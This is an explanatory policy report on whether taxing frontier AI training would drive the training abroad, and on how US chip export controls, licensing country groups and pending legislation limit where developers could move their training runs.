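# Chip export controls and supply chokepoints as limits on moving AI training abroad to escape a tax

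## How could a tax on frontier training make it move abroad?

Frontier training produces the most capable AI models of its time. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and only a few companies, most of them American, can afford it. Governments and researchers are discussing many ways to tax AI, and one is to tax this training. A trained model is a computer file, so a developer can train it in one country and sell its use in all the others. A country that taxes training inside its borders therefore gives developers a reason to move it abroad, and economists call such movement leakage. The amount of leakage depends heavily on access to chips, because very few firms can make them and the United States and its allies restrict their export.

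### What the tax would charge

The most direct tax on training would charge a set number of dollars per quintillion computing operations. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes a similar compute tax, a levy on the computing power used to train models, and adds that the tax base shrinks as training grows more efficient. A government could also tax the chips or the use of the data centre that houses them. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) has separate entries for data-centre electricity, cloud computing, computer equipment and an AI chip tariff or export fee.

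All of these tax bases have a location, which is why taxing them can cause leakage. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, prefer to tax the use of AI, because the customer's country can collect the tax wherever the servers are. Their token tax is a surcharge on each unit of text a model processes for a paying user. They concede that a tax on operations may be easier to audit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests the same idea. As the simulated country's share of AI computing fell from 100% to 20%, its levy on AI value still raised about 3.7% of output. This result is nearly true by construction, since the levy's base doesn't depend on where the servers are.

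A token tax is a poor way to tax training because, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, it mostly misses the upstream work that produces the models. A tax on purchases of data-centre computing would cover training, but a company could avoid it by building its own data centre unless the tax also covered internal use.

The AI-risk case for taxing training applies an argument that the economist Arthur Pigou made about factory smoke in 1920. When an activity harms people who have no part in it, a tax can make the producer take that harm into account. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk from AI as a harm of this kind. Developers collect the gains from frontier models, while everyone, including later generations, bears the risk of disaster from severe misuse or loss of control. Faivre and Cen also think that when a harm arises in production and is hard to reverse,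 the tax should sit close to production, which favours taxing training over taxing use. A corrective tax should equal the harm done by one more unit of activity, but they call the probability and size of catastrophic harm "inherently speculative", so any legislature would have to guess the rate.

How much leakage matters also depends on the reason for the tax. If the tax is meant to relieve a town of high water and electricity bills, it still works when the data centre moves abroad. But the move does almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model is about as dangerous wherever it was trained. The taxing country also loses the revenue and probably some of its oversight.

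No country appears to have a tax on frontier training as of early December 2026. In May, governments wanted to tax AI but could not say exactly what they would tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* covers two bills that have since reached the US Congress. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and Senator Bernie Sanders's would take a one-time payment in stock from large AI companies. Neither would tax training runs. In Australia, Senator David Pocock called in October for a 5% levy on AI data centres, according to The Point's *'Imagine siding with the tech bros'*.

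The closest thing in force to a tax on frontier training is the US state of Virginia's tax on the electricity data centres use. Virginia charges operators $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028 and caps collections at $600 million a year, according to Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. The state also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which saved the industry $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, more than the new tax can raise in a year.

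### Leakage and its two forms

Leakage is a ratio:

leakage = extra taxable activity abroad ÷ fall in taxable activity at home

Leakage is the increase in training abroad that the tax causes, divided by the decrease it causes at home. Suppose a tax cuts training at home by 100 units and raises it abroad by 40. Leakage is 40%, and the world total falls by 60 units. At 100% leakage, the tax moves training abroad without reducing the total. Leakage can even exceed 100%, for instance if cheap power in the new country leads the developer to train more than it would have at home. For frontier training, it makes sense to measure these changes in computing operations, since the price of a chip-hour varies from place to place.

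Leakage includes only the training that a tax causes to move abroad, and companies build abroad for many other reasons. The think tank ITIF opposes taxing AI computing, and its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) notes that AI firms are already looking for foreign sites because American policymakers resist new data centres at home. It names Brazil and Mexico as the newest hotspots and the United Arab Emirates as a country with long-standing ambitions. A data centre that would have been built in Brazil without the tax does not count as leakage, even if it looks like a response to the tax.

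A tax on frontier training can increase training abroad in two ways. In relocation, the taxed developer trains its own models in another country. In rival expansion, a different developer, which the tax does not reach, trains more as a result. The rival may win customers from a taxed competitor whose models have become more expensive or fallen behind, and spend the new revenue on training. It may also get chips that the taxed developer no longer buys, which could matter a great deal when chips are scarce.

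The remedies also differ. In theory, a government could deal with relocation by taxing its own companies on their training worldwide. But that tax would not apply to foreign rivals, and it would give companies a reason to move their headquarters abroad.

ITIF argues that a tax would not hinder AI development globally and would only send investment and innovation elsewhere, which implies leakage of about 100%. ITIF gives no estimate to support this and does not say whether the taxed companies or their competitors would do the extra training.

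### The reference run

What a foreign site would need to host a frontier training run depends on the run's size. The example here is a run of 10^27 operations that takes 100 days on Nvidia Blackwell chips.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip (assumed) | 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second |
| Share of that peak achieved in training (assumed) | 40% |
| Useful speed of one chip | 10^15 operations a second |
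| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |
| Work done by one chip | about 8.6 × 10^21 operations |
| Chips needed for 10^27 operations | about 116,000 |
| Power per chip, with its share of networking and cooling (assumed) | 2 kilowatts |
| Power for the whole run | about 230 megawatts |
| Electricity used | about 560 gigawatt-hours |

The chip count depends on the assumed chip speed and training time. The assumed speed is for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. A developer that trains mostly with 8-bit numbers gets nearly twice the speed and needs far fewer chips. A site with 58,000 chips could do the same run in 200 days, so a small foreign site may still be useful, though slow.

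Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, half the size of the example run. There may be larger ones, because outsiders have to estimate most of these figures. One forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts a 2026 model at 1.3 × 10^27 operations and identifies it as "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well. This outsider's guess suggests that the example run is about the size of the largest runs of 2026.

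Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that pace, the largest runs go from 10^27 to 10^28 operations in about 17 months. In the forum post, a 2028 model uses 2 × 10^28 operations, twenty times the reference run. A foreign site that can hold a frontier run today may therefore be too small for one two years from now. Smaller runs are also becoming more common. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations, and if the trend continues, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

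### What has to move

To move training abroad, a developer first needs chips there, and it may not own the ones it uses now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five leading developers and notes that some of them mainly rent their computing from other companies. A developer that rents may only need to sign with a provider that has capacity abroad, while one that owns its chips has to ship them or buy a second set.

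The chips need a building that can supply the reference run's 230 megawatts without interruption, which is nearly a quarter of the output of a large nuclear reactor. A new site of that size usually takes years to plan, connect and build, so in the short run a developer can only move training to a site that somebody has already built, or nearly finished, for some other reason.

The chips in the building exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so a slow network leaves them waiting for data. If poor networking cut the achieved share of peak speed from 40% to 30%, the same run would need about 154,000 chips to finish in the same time, or 133 days with the original number of chips. The link back to the home country can be ordinary, because a finished model is a file of perhaps a few terabytes.

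Staff are probably the smallest obstacle. The site needs technicians, but researchers can supervise a run from another continent. Irwin and colleagues say that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower tax rates, and they cite work by Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva on the international mobility of inventors. That work concerns where inventors choose to live, but a company can put 116,000 chips abroad without moving its scientists.

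Last, the chips must be legally allowed in the country. A developer can meet the other requirements by spending enough money, but that may not work for this one, because export controls can bar the chips from a country whatever the developer would pay.

### When moving pays

If a lawful site exists, the developer gains from moving when

tax saved > added cost of training abroad + cost of delay

The tax saved is the home tax minus any similar tax the new country charges. The added cost includes more expensive electricity, higher rent and extra security. The cost of delay is the number of months lost multiplied by what a month's lead is worth to the company.

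By a rough estimate, delay matters most in deciding whether to move a run abroad. The reference run uses about 278 million chip-hours, which would cost about $830 million at an assumed $3 an hour. A tax like Virginia's would add about $6 million, less than 1%, and nobody would move a run to save that. Suppose instead that the tax is 20%, or about $165 million, and that a foreign site costs 5% more than the home one, or about $40 million. Moving would then save $125 million before any delay. If a late model costs the company $500 million a month in lost business, a delay of eight days would cancel that saving.

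A training run that already has a site is therefore hard to move, but a developer that plans on a foreign site from the start may lose no time at all, and then a 20% tax easily outweighs a 5% cost difference. Relocation should show up first in where companies build new data centres, long before they shut down existing ones. A tax announced years in advance could also push more training abroad than one that arrives suddenly, even though long notice is normally good tax policy.

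No training moves abroad until the tax passes a certain rate, and then a great deal might move at once. Faivre and Cen argue that, for AI taxes in general, a small change in the tax can produce a large change in behaviour where firms face yes-or-no choices, such as whether to relocate.

Governments can change how much a developer saves by moving training abroad or how much the move costs. Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that on 20 November President Trump promised "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. Trump gave no rate or date and had not yet told officials about the idea. If it became law, the tax would discourage American developers from relocating by raising their cost of training abroad. It would not affect expansion by foreign rivals, because they would not pay it.

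Faivre and Cen would rather reduce the savings from moving by having several jurisdictions adopt the tax together. They argue that data-centre taxes give companies a reason to take their computing to a lower-tax state or country, and that without coordination, mobile firms may shift where they train and run models. They expect the problem to be worst for taxes tied to domestic AI infrastructure, and they see this as a reason to tax consumption too, or to combine several instruments. They do not estimate how much training would leave. Their warning also applies only if AI firms can relocate their mobile activities, which for frontier training depends on whether firms can lawfully take the chips with them.

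## Which countries do United States chip controls close?

As of early December 2026, US export controls almost completely cut off China, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes from the chips that frontier training needs. Saudi Arabia and most other Gulf states can receive these chips only under a US licence. Since 19 November, the same has applied to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies there with American parents. Most of Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, India and Mexico remain open. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, decides who gets a licence.

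The controls also depend on the buyer's nationality. A company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for these chips anywhere outside the United States, even in an open country. So the country list mainly limits relocation, while the ownership rule limits expansion by rival Chinese developers. Neither rule limits an untaxed French or Japanese developer that builds at home.

### How US law applies to chips made in Taiwan

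Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the chipmaker TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A chip can travel from there to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export regulations to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment.

For advanced chips, the rule has a product test and a destination test. Under the product test, the chip must belong to a controlled class, and either the chip itself or essential equipment in the factory that made it must be the direct product of listed US technology or software. Almost every advanced chip meets this test, because TSMC's factories use American tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers use American software.

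The rule's destination test covered chips bound for China in 2022, and BIS extended it to several dozen more countries in 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS never enforced, made the scope global. BIS repealed most of that plan in November 2026 but kept the global scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. The same rules therefore apply to chips from Taiwan and California, which need no licence for France but may need one for Malaysia.

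The United States can enforce the rule without the agreement of Taiwan's government. If TSMC shipped chips in breach of the rule, the United States could fine the company and cut it off from the American tools, spare parts and software its factories need.

A Chinese company might try to avoid the controls on Nvidia's chips by designing its own and ordering them from TSMC through a subsidiary in a third country. Since January 2025, chipmakers and packaging firms have had to presume that any advanced processor they handle is a controlled data-centre chip, unless its designer has US approval or they can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS removed some of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in countries that need a chip licence. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the change in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*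 (2026), saying it restores limits on Chinese shell companies that the Biden administration had introduced and that BIS was not fully enforcing. The change affects rivals' ability to expand, but would hardly affect a taxed developer that buys finished chips from Nvidia.

### Which chips need a licence

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers used

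The Blackwell chip in the reference run performs 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,500 × 16 = 40,000. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the result is again 40,000. If a chip's results differ between number formats, its TPP is the highest of them.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest class, 3A090.a. The Blackwell chip has more than eight times that TPP. BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is in the strictest class if its density is at least 5.92. Without this second measure, a company could split one powerful processor into several small ones and export them freely. Somewhat weaker chips fall into a second class, 3A090.b.

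The table applies the formula to some well-known chips, using their makers' published specifications. It includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory, because the rules on sales to China also limit it.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 16 | about 2,400 | 4,000 |
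| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 16 | about 10,700 | 2,900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 | 8 | about 20,100 | 4,900 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 16 | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 | 8 | about 36,900 | 7,400 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, as in the reference run | 2,500 | 16 | 40,000 | 8,000 |

The controls cover Google's and Amazon's own chips, because the thresholds depend on performance regardless of the maker. Both companies use many of these chips in their own data centres and rent out time on them, but sending a chip to a company's own building in another country is still an export. A developer therefore cannot train in more countries by switching from Nvidia's chips to Google's.

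### How the rules developed up to 2025

BIS introduced the controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. At first a chip needed a licence only if it combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections, the A800 and later the H800. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with tests based on TPP and performance density, and extended the controls to more countries. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, described these changes as closing loopholes and cited press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year.

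Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits. In April 2025 the US government required an export licence for it anyway. By August the government had agreed to grant licences in exchange for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China.

BIS added more foreign direct product rules, aimed mostly at chipmaking equipment, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The AI Diffusion Rule followed a month later. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal the rule for another eighteen months.

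### Sales to China since January 2026

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, so it normally refused them. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, the MI325X is just below the TPP limit, and Blackwell chips exceed both.

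The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau add up to no more than 50% of the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The sale delays no American order and takes no factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The buyer screens the people to whom it gives remote access.
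- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests samples from every shipment there before export.

Only exports from the United States qualify, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China. The day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and a few similar chips. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt, but chips bound for China are not, so the government collects a share of each sale. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the import.

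The 50% cap could still allow a large run in China. An H200 is about 40% as fast as the Blackwell chip in the reference run, so a Chinese developer would need about 293,000 of them to finish the run in 100 days. Nvidia could send that many once it had delivered about 585,000 to American customers.

A tax on training in the United States could either reduce or increase H200 sales to China. If American customers bought 100 fewer H200s because of the tax, the cap on sales to China would fall by 50. But Nvidia could then more easily show that its Chinese orders don't delay American ones. The net effect depends on whether the cap or the chip shortage is limiting sales.

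Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. BIS had expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year.

The January rule left in place BIS's presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want H200s for data centres outside China. A Chinese developer therefore has a better chance of a licence for the chip at home than in Malaysia.

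### Chinese-owned companies in other countries

Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send controlled chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the controls just by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

For about a year, however, exporters were unsure whether this requirement was still in force. As Wise (2026) explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the same section as its new worldwide licence. When BIS said it would not enforce the new parts, exporters could not tell whether it had also dropped the old requirement. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability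 Office, which audits the government for Congress, made the confusion worse, even though the office cannot make BIS enforce a rule.

BIS clarified on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the license requirement had always applied to every destination outside the United States. It allowed operators of genuine data centres to keep using the chips they already had until further notice. The guidance confirms continued enforcement only for the most strictly controlled class of chips, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* adds that the requirement still covers the weaker 3A090.b class.

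The words "outside the United States" leave a gap. McGuire notes that anyone can sell AI chips to a Chinese company's American affiliate without a licence, and describes one such affiliate as a main supplier of chips to a firm now accused of diverting them to China. The gap matters less for training, because a Chinese-owned developer that trained its models in the United States would owe a US training tax like any other developer.

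### The country list since November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now determines where a developer can take its chips. BIS published it on 19 November as Federal Register document 2026-23529. As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It restored licence requirements for three existing groups of countries and extended them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert chips. It also requires a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that rents large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies.

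US export law sorts countries into lettered groups, and three of them matter for chips. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 contains those that raise missile-technology concerns, and D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo. A country can be in more than one group, in which case the strictest treatment applies.

| Status | Country group | Possible training hosts | Treatment of controlled chips |
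|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None of the groups below | Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, India, Mexico | No licence, unless the buyer has a parent in a restricted country or the data centre serves such companies on a large scale |
| Licensed | The five countries added in November 2026 | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | Licence, except for companies with US headquarters or a US parent |
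| Licensed | D:4 | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman; the United Arab Emirates, on better terms since July 2026 | Licence |
| Licensed | D:1 | Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan | Licence |
| Restricted | D:5 and Macau | China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for H200-class exports to China and Macau |

Israel belongs to D:4 but probably remains open, because the 2023 rule exempted members of D:1 and D:4 that were also on a list of US partners. Singapore was also on that list, so being on it doesn't guarantee that a country remains open.

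ITIF named Brazil and Mexico among the new hotspots for data centres, but chip exports to Brazil now need a licence, while Mexico remains open. The difference may be small for an American developer, because the exemption covers American developers in Brazil, but a British or Japanese developer moving there to escape a tax at home would have to apply for a licence.

The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. A presumption of denial makes the requirement close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, a shipment may go ahead, but the exporter cannot know how long the decision will take or what conditions BIS will attach. A developer planning a 116,000-chip site in a country subject to the requirement therefore commits money to land and power before it knows whether it will get the chips.

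The requirement applies to exports into the country and to transfers within it, when a chip changes owner or use. Chips that were already in Malaysia on 19 November and stay with the same owner for the same purpose generally need no new licence. Companies that already had large sites in the five countries therefore have an advantage over newcomers, at least until they need to replace their chips.

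The list can also grow quickly, because the Secretary of Commerce may add a country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US system. An open country where companies suddenly build many data centres could draw this scrutiny, particularly if some of the data centres' customers turn out to have Chinese parent companies.

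### What Taiwan and other countries control themselves

Taiwan has its own export controls, but nothing like the American list of open and licensed countries for AI chips. Exporters need a government permit for goods on a list of strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of foreign companies that require special scrutiny.

The European Union added some advanced computing chips to its list of controlled goods in 2025. Japan and the Netherlands have concentrated their controls on chipmaking machines. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin. This helps Washington stop chips from leaving Malaysia but does not limit their arrival.

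US law therefore sets most of the limits on where finished AI chips can go. If Washington relaxed its list, allied laws would probably not keep the same countries closed. TSMC would have to comply with a tighter list even if Taiwan's own law were looser.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Almost all of these controls are regulations, which an administration can change without a vote in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would put one of them into law. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that it would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. H200 sales could continue case by case, subject to that 30-day review.

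Senators from both parties introduced their version of the bill on 30 April 2026, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). By July, lawmakers were trying to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). One of the related bills would require chipmakers to track where their chips are, and the other would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

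The act was not yet law on 5 December, but McGuire judged then that Congress was likely to pass all three bills by the end of the year. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the main risk to the chip measures is that negotiators remove them. Negotiators removed a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

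The act would do little to change where an American developer could relocate, because BIS already presumes denial of licenses for Blackwell chips in China. It would instead affect Chinese rivals, because an administration could no longer offer them Blackwells in exchange for concessions elsewhere, at least until the 18 months were over.

### How often the rules change

A large data centre takes years to plan and build, and its owner expects to use it for longer still. The chip rules have changed much faster than that. In 2026 alone, BIS made these changes:

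| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Case-by-case review for H200-class sales to China |
| 3 February | Cambodia leaves group D:5 |
| April | A deadline in the rules for chip designers moves from 13 April to the end of the year |
| 31 May | Guidance on companies with Chinese parents |
| July | Better terms for the United Arab Emirates |
| 19 November | Licences for five more countries, and repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule |

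Some of these changes had little to do with AI. BIS moved Cambodia because the State Department had lifted an arms embargo (*Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia*, 2026). BIS's April 2026 rule appeared in the Federal Register only four days before the old deadline for chip designers. In September 2025, BIS also extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Six weeks later, it suspended this change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

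It is also hard to know which part of the government to watch. BIS announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which do not normally write export controls.

At the start of 2025, for example, a developer without Chinese owners could bring chips into Malaysia without a licence. That January, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips the country could receive. It dropped the rule in May, then imposed a licence requirement in November 2026. A non-American developer that broke ground in Malaysia in early 2025 could have seen the rules change three times before its site was ready.

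Importing chips before the rules tighten would protect a developer only temporarily. Frontier training runs are growing so quickly that the site will soon need more or faster chips, and every later shipment depends on the country staying open to chip exports. That uncertainty makes moving abroad less attractive, and it should push developers who do move towards countries such as Canada or the United Kingdom, where a future licence requirement seems least likely.

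## Do the controls stop American developers from training abroad?

The controls do very little to stop American developers from training abroad. BIS wrote them to keep advanced chips away from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and an American company that takes its chips to Canada does not undermine that aim. The controls are a serious legal obstacle to relocation only in places such as China and most of the Gulf, where a developer escaping a US tax has little need to go.

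### Leaving through open, licensed and restricted countries

An American developer needs no licence to do the reference run, on about 116,000 Blackwell chips, in an open country such as Canada or Norway. The rules don't limit how many chips it may bring, and it can ship chips it already owns or have new ones sent straight from Taiwan. If it rents, it should check that the site has no large Chinese-owned customers, since they would trigger a licence requirement.

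American companies already build in open countries on a large scale. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* that Google has committed €13 billion to computing infrastructure in Finland. Amazon's cloud business plans to invest €18 billion in Germany in 2027, partly in data centres. A developer that wanted to avoid a training tax could use sites like these.

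The developer could also keep the finished model abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. BIS removed that control in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster note.

An American developer needs a licence in Saudi Arabia or Qatar, just as a foreign one does. In the United Arab Emirates, however, BIS has named some American companies that get better terms. The wait for a licence may matter more than the risk of refusal. In the earlier example, an eight-day delay cancelled the gain from moving the reference run, so a developer with a run ready to start would lose far more from a three-month licence review than it saved in tax. But a developer that applied while its site was under construction might lose nothing.

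The controls almost entirely bar Blackwell chips from China, whoever owns them. An American developer could in theory apply to use H200s there under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January policy, but it would then be training its most valuable model within reach of the Chinese government. A 20% saving on computing seems too small to justify that risk.

### The exclusion for American companies

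In Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, the November 2026 licence requirement does not apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security made this exclusion conditional on reporting. According to Morrison Foerster, the American company has to be the final recipient or the user of the chips, and whoever exports, re-exports or transfers them has to report. A supplier therefore files the report when it sends new servers from Taiwan to an American developer's site in Malaysia, and the developer files it when it ships its own chips there from Texas.

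Reporting is much less of a burden than applying for a licence, because the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. But the exclusion applies only if the exporter meets the reporting requirements, so a careless exporter could ship controlled chips without a required licence.

The exclusion works best for a developer that owns its chips or rents them from an American cloud company. If it rents from a Malaysian company, that company receives the chips and would normally need a licence. The developer might argue that it is the real user, but this argument looks weak. BIS took the position in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, a customer who only logs in from California has received nothing, and the company running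 the machines is the one using the chips.

The exclusion treats the two forms of leakage differently. An American developer can relocate to Malaysia without applying for a licence, but a French developer has to apply for one to expand there. The exclusion also gives companies a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States. If Congress taxed American developers on their training worldwide, a developer that moved its headquarters to Canada to escape the tax would lose its licence-free access to these five countries. That is probably a small deterrent, because the developer could still use all the open countries.

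The November rule may still slow American developers temporarily. Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that at least two chipmakers suspended some shipments in response to it. Suppliers may hold back orders for American companies too while they work out which customers need a licence.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed

The Bureau of Industry and Security once planned to limit how much of their computing power American companies could put abroad. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the full text of the bureau's AI Diffusion Rule, created an approval called "universal validated end user" for companies from the United States and 18 listed allies. An approved company could have built data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each shipment, provided it kept most of its computing power in the United States and allied countries.

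BIS measured the limits in TPP, so a weak chip counted for less than a strong one. For an American company with one million identical chips, they work out as follows:

| Location | Largest share allowed | Chips allowed | Room for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 | Four runs at once, in allied countries |
| All countries outside the United States and the 18 allies | 25% | 250,000 | Only by spreading a run over two or more countries |
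| Any one country outside the United States and the 18 allies | 7% | 70,000 | The run would take 166 days instead of 100 |

India was not among the 18 allies, so a chip there would have counted towards all three overlapping limits. Under these limits, a company would have needed about 1.7 million chips worldwide to do the reference run in India in 100 days. India is now an open destination, so the same company could send all its chips there.

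The 50% limit meant that a company could not have more computing power abroad than at home. Suppose it had 800,000 chips in the United States and 200,000 abroad when a training tax began. It could have moved 300,000 chips out before reaching the limit. After that, it would have had to remove one chip abroad for each chip it retired at home, so a tax that shrank its American operations would also have reduced its foreign capacity.

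But the rule would still have left ways to avoid the tax. It limited where a company kept its chips but not how it used them. A developer with 500,000 chips in Canada and 500,000 at home could have trained all its models in Canada and used the chips at home to serve customers. It would have complied with the rule and owed no American training tax. The limits also counted only chips owned by a company or its affiliates, so a developer that rented chips would not have used up its own allowance, although the chips might have counted against the owner's.

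A company could also have avoided the 50% limit by not seeking the universal approval. A separate exception let American and allied companies send chips to the 18 allies without a licence, provided the recipient certified that it would keep the chips from barred users. For orders above the equivalent of about 6,300 Blackwell chips, BIS also required a copy of the certificate. A developer content to train in Canada, Norway or Japan therefore had little reason to seek the universal approval and accept its limits.

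BIS offered another approval for data centres in a single country, which would have allowed each company about 107,000 Blackwell chips per country by the end of 2026 and 127,000 in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep such sites about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. The reference run needs a number of chips between the two limits, so a company with this approval could have done it at full speed only from 2027. Buyers without either approval in a country outside the allied group would normally have shared about 20,000 Blackwell chips through 2027.

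BIS was worried about theft and diversion, and did not aim to keep all American training at home. It concluded that American developers "may need to build large clusters" abroad for the United States to keep its lead in AI. The limits steered those clusters towards allies, where a developer avoiding a tax would probably want to go anyway. Since the rule's repeal, no such limit applies to American companies.

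### Trump's threatened tax

On 20 November 2026, the day after the exclusion for American companies took effect, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them* (Rainey, 2026) quotes him saying first that he would not allow companies to build abroad, and then that they could but would have to pay. Mollman reports that Trump also said his administration would stop a proposed data centre in Finland.

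Trump's explanation was that China would otherwise "take all of them". He may have been thinking of the Chinese companies that have trained models in foreign data centres, but the November rule already deals with those. A tax on every American data centre abroad would also hit sites with no Chinese customers.

Trump's tax threat has no clear legal basis. Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that only Congress can impose federal taxes, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask it to. Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that he gave no details of enforcement. No bill, executive order or tax rate appears to have followed by 5 December.

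If Congress did pass such a tax, it would add a term to the condition for moving:

tax saved > added cost of training abroad + cost of delay + charge on the foreign site

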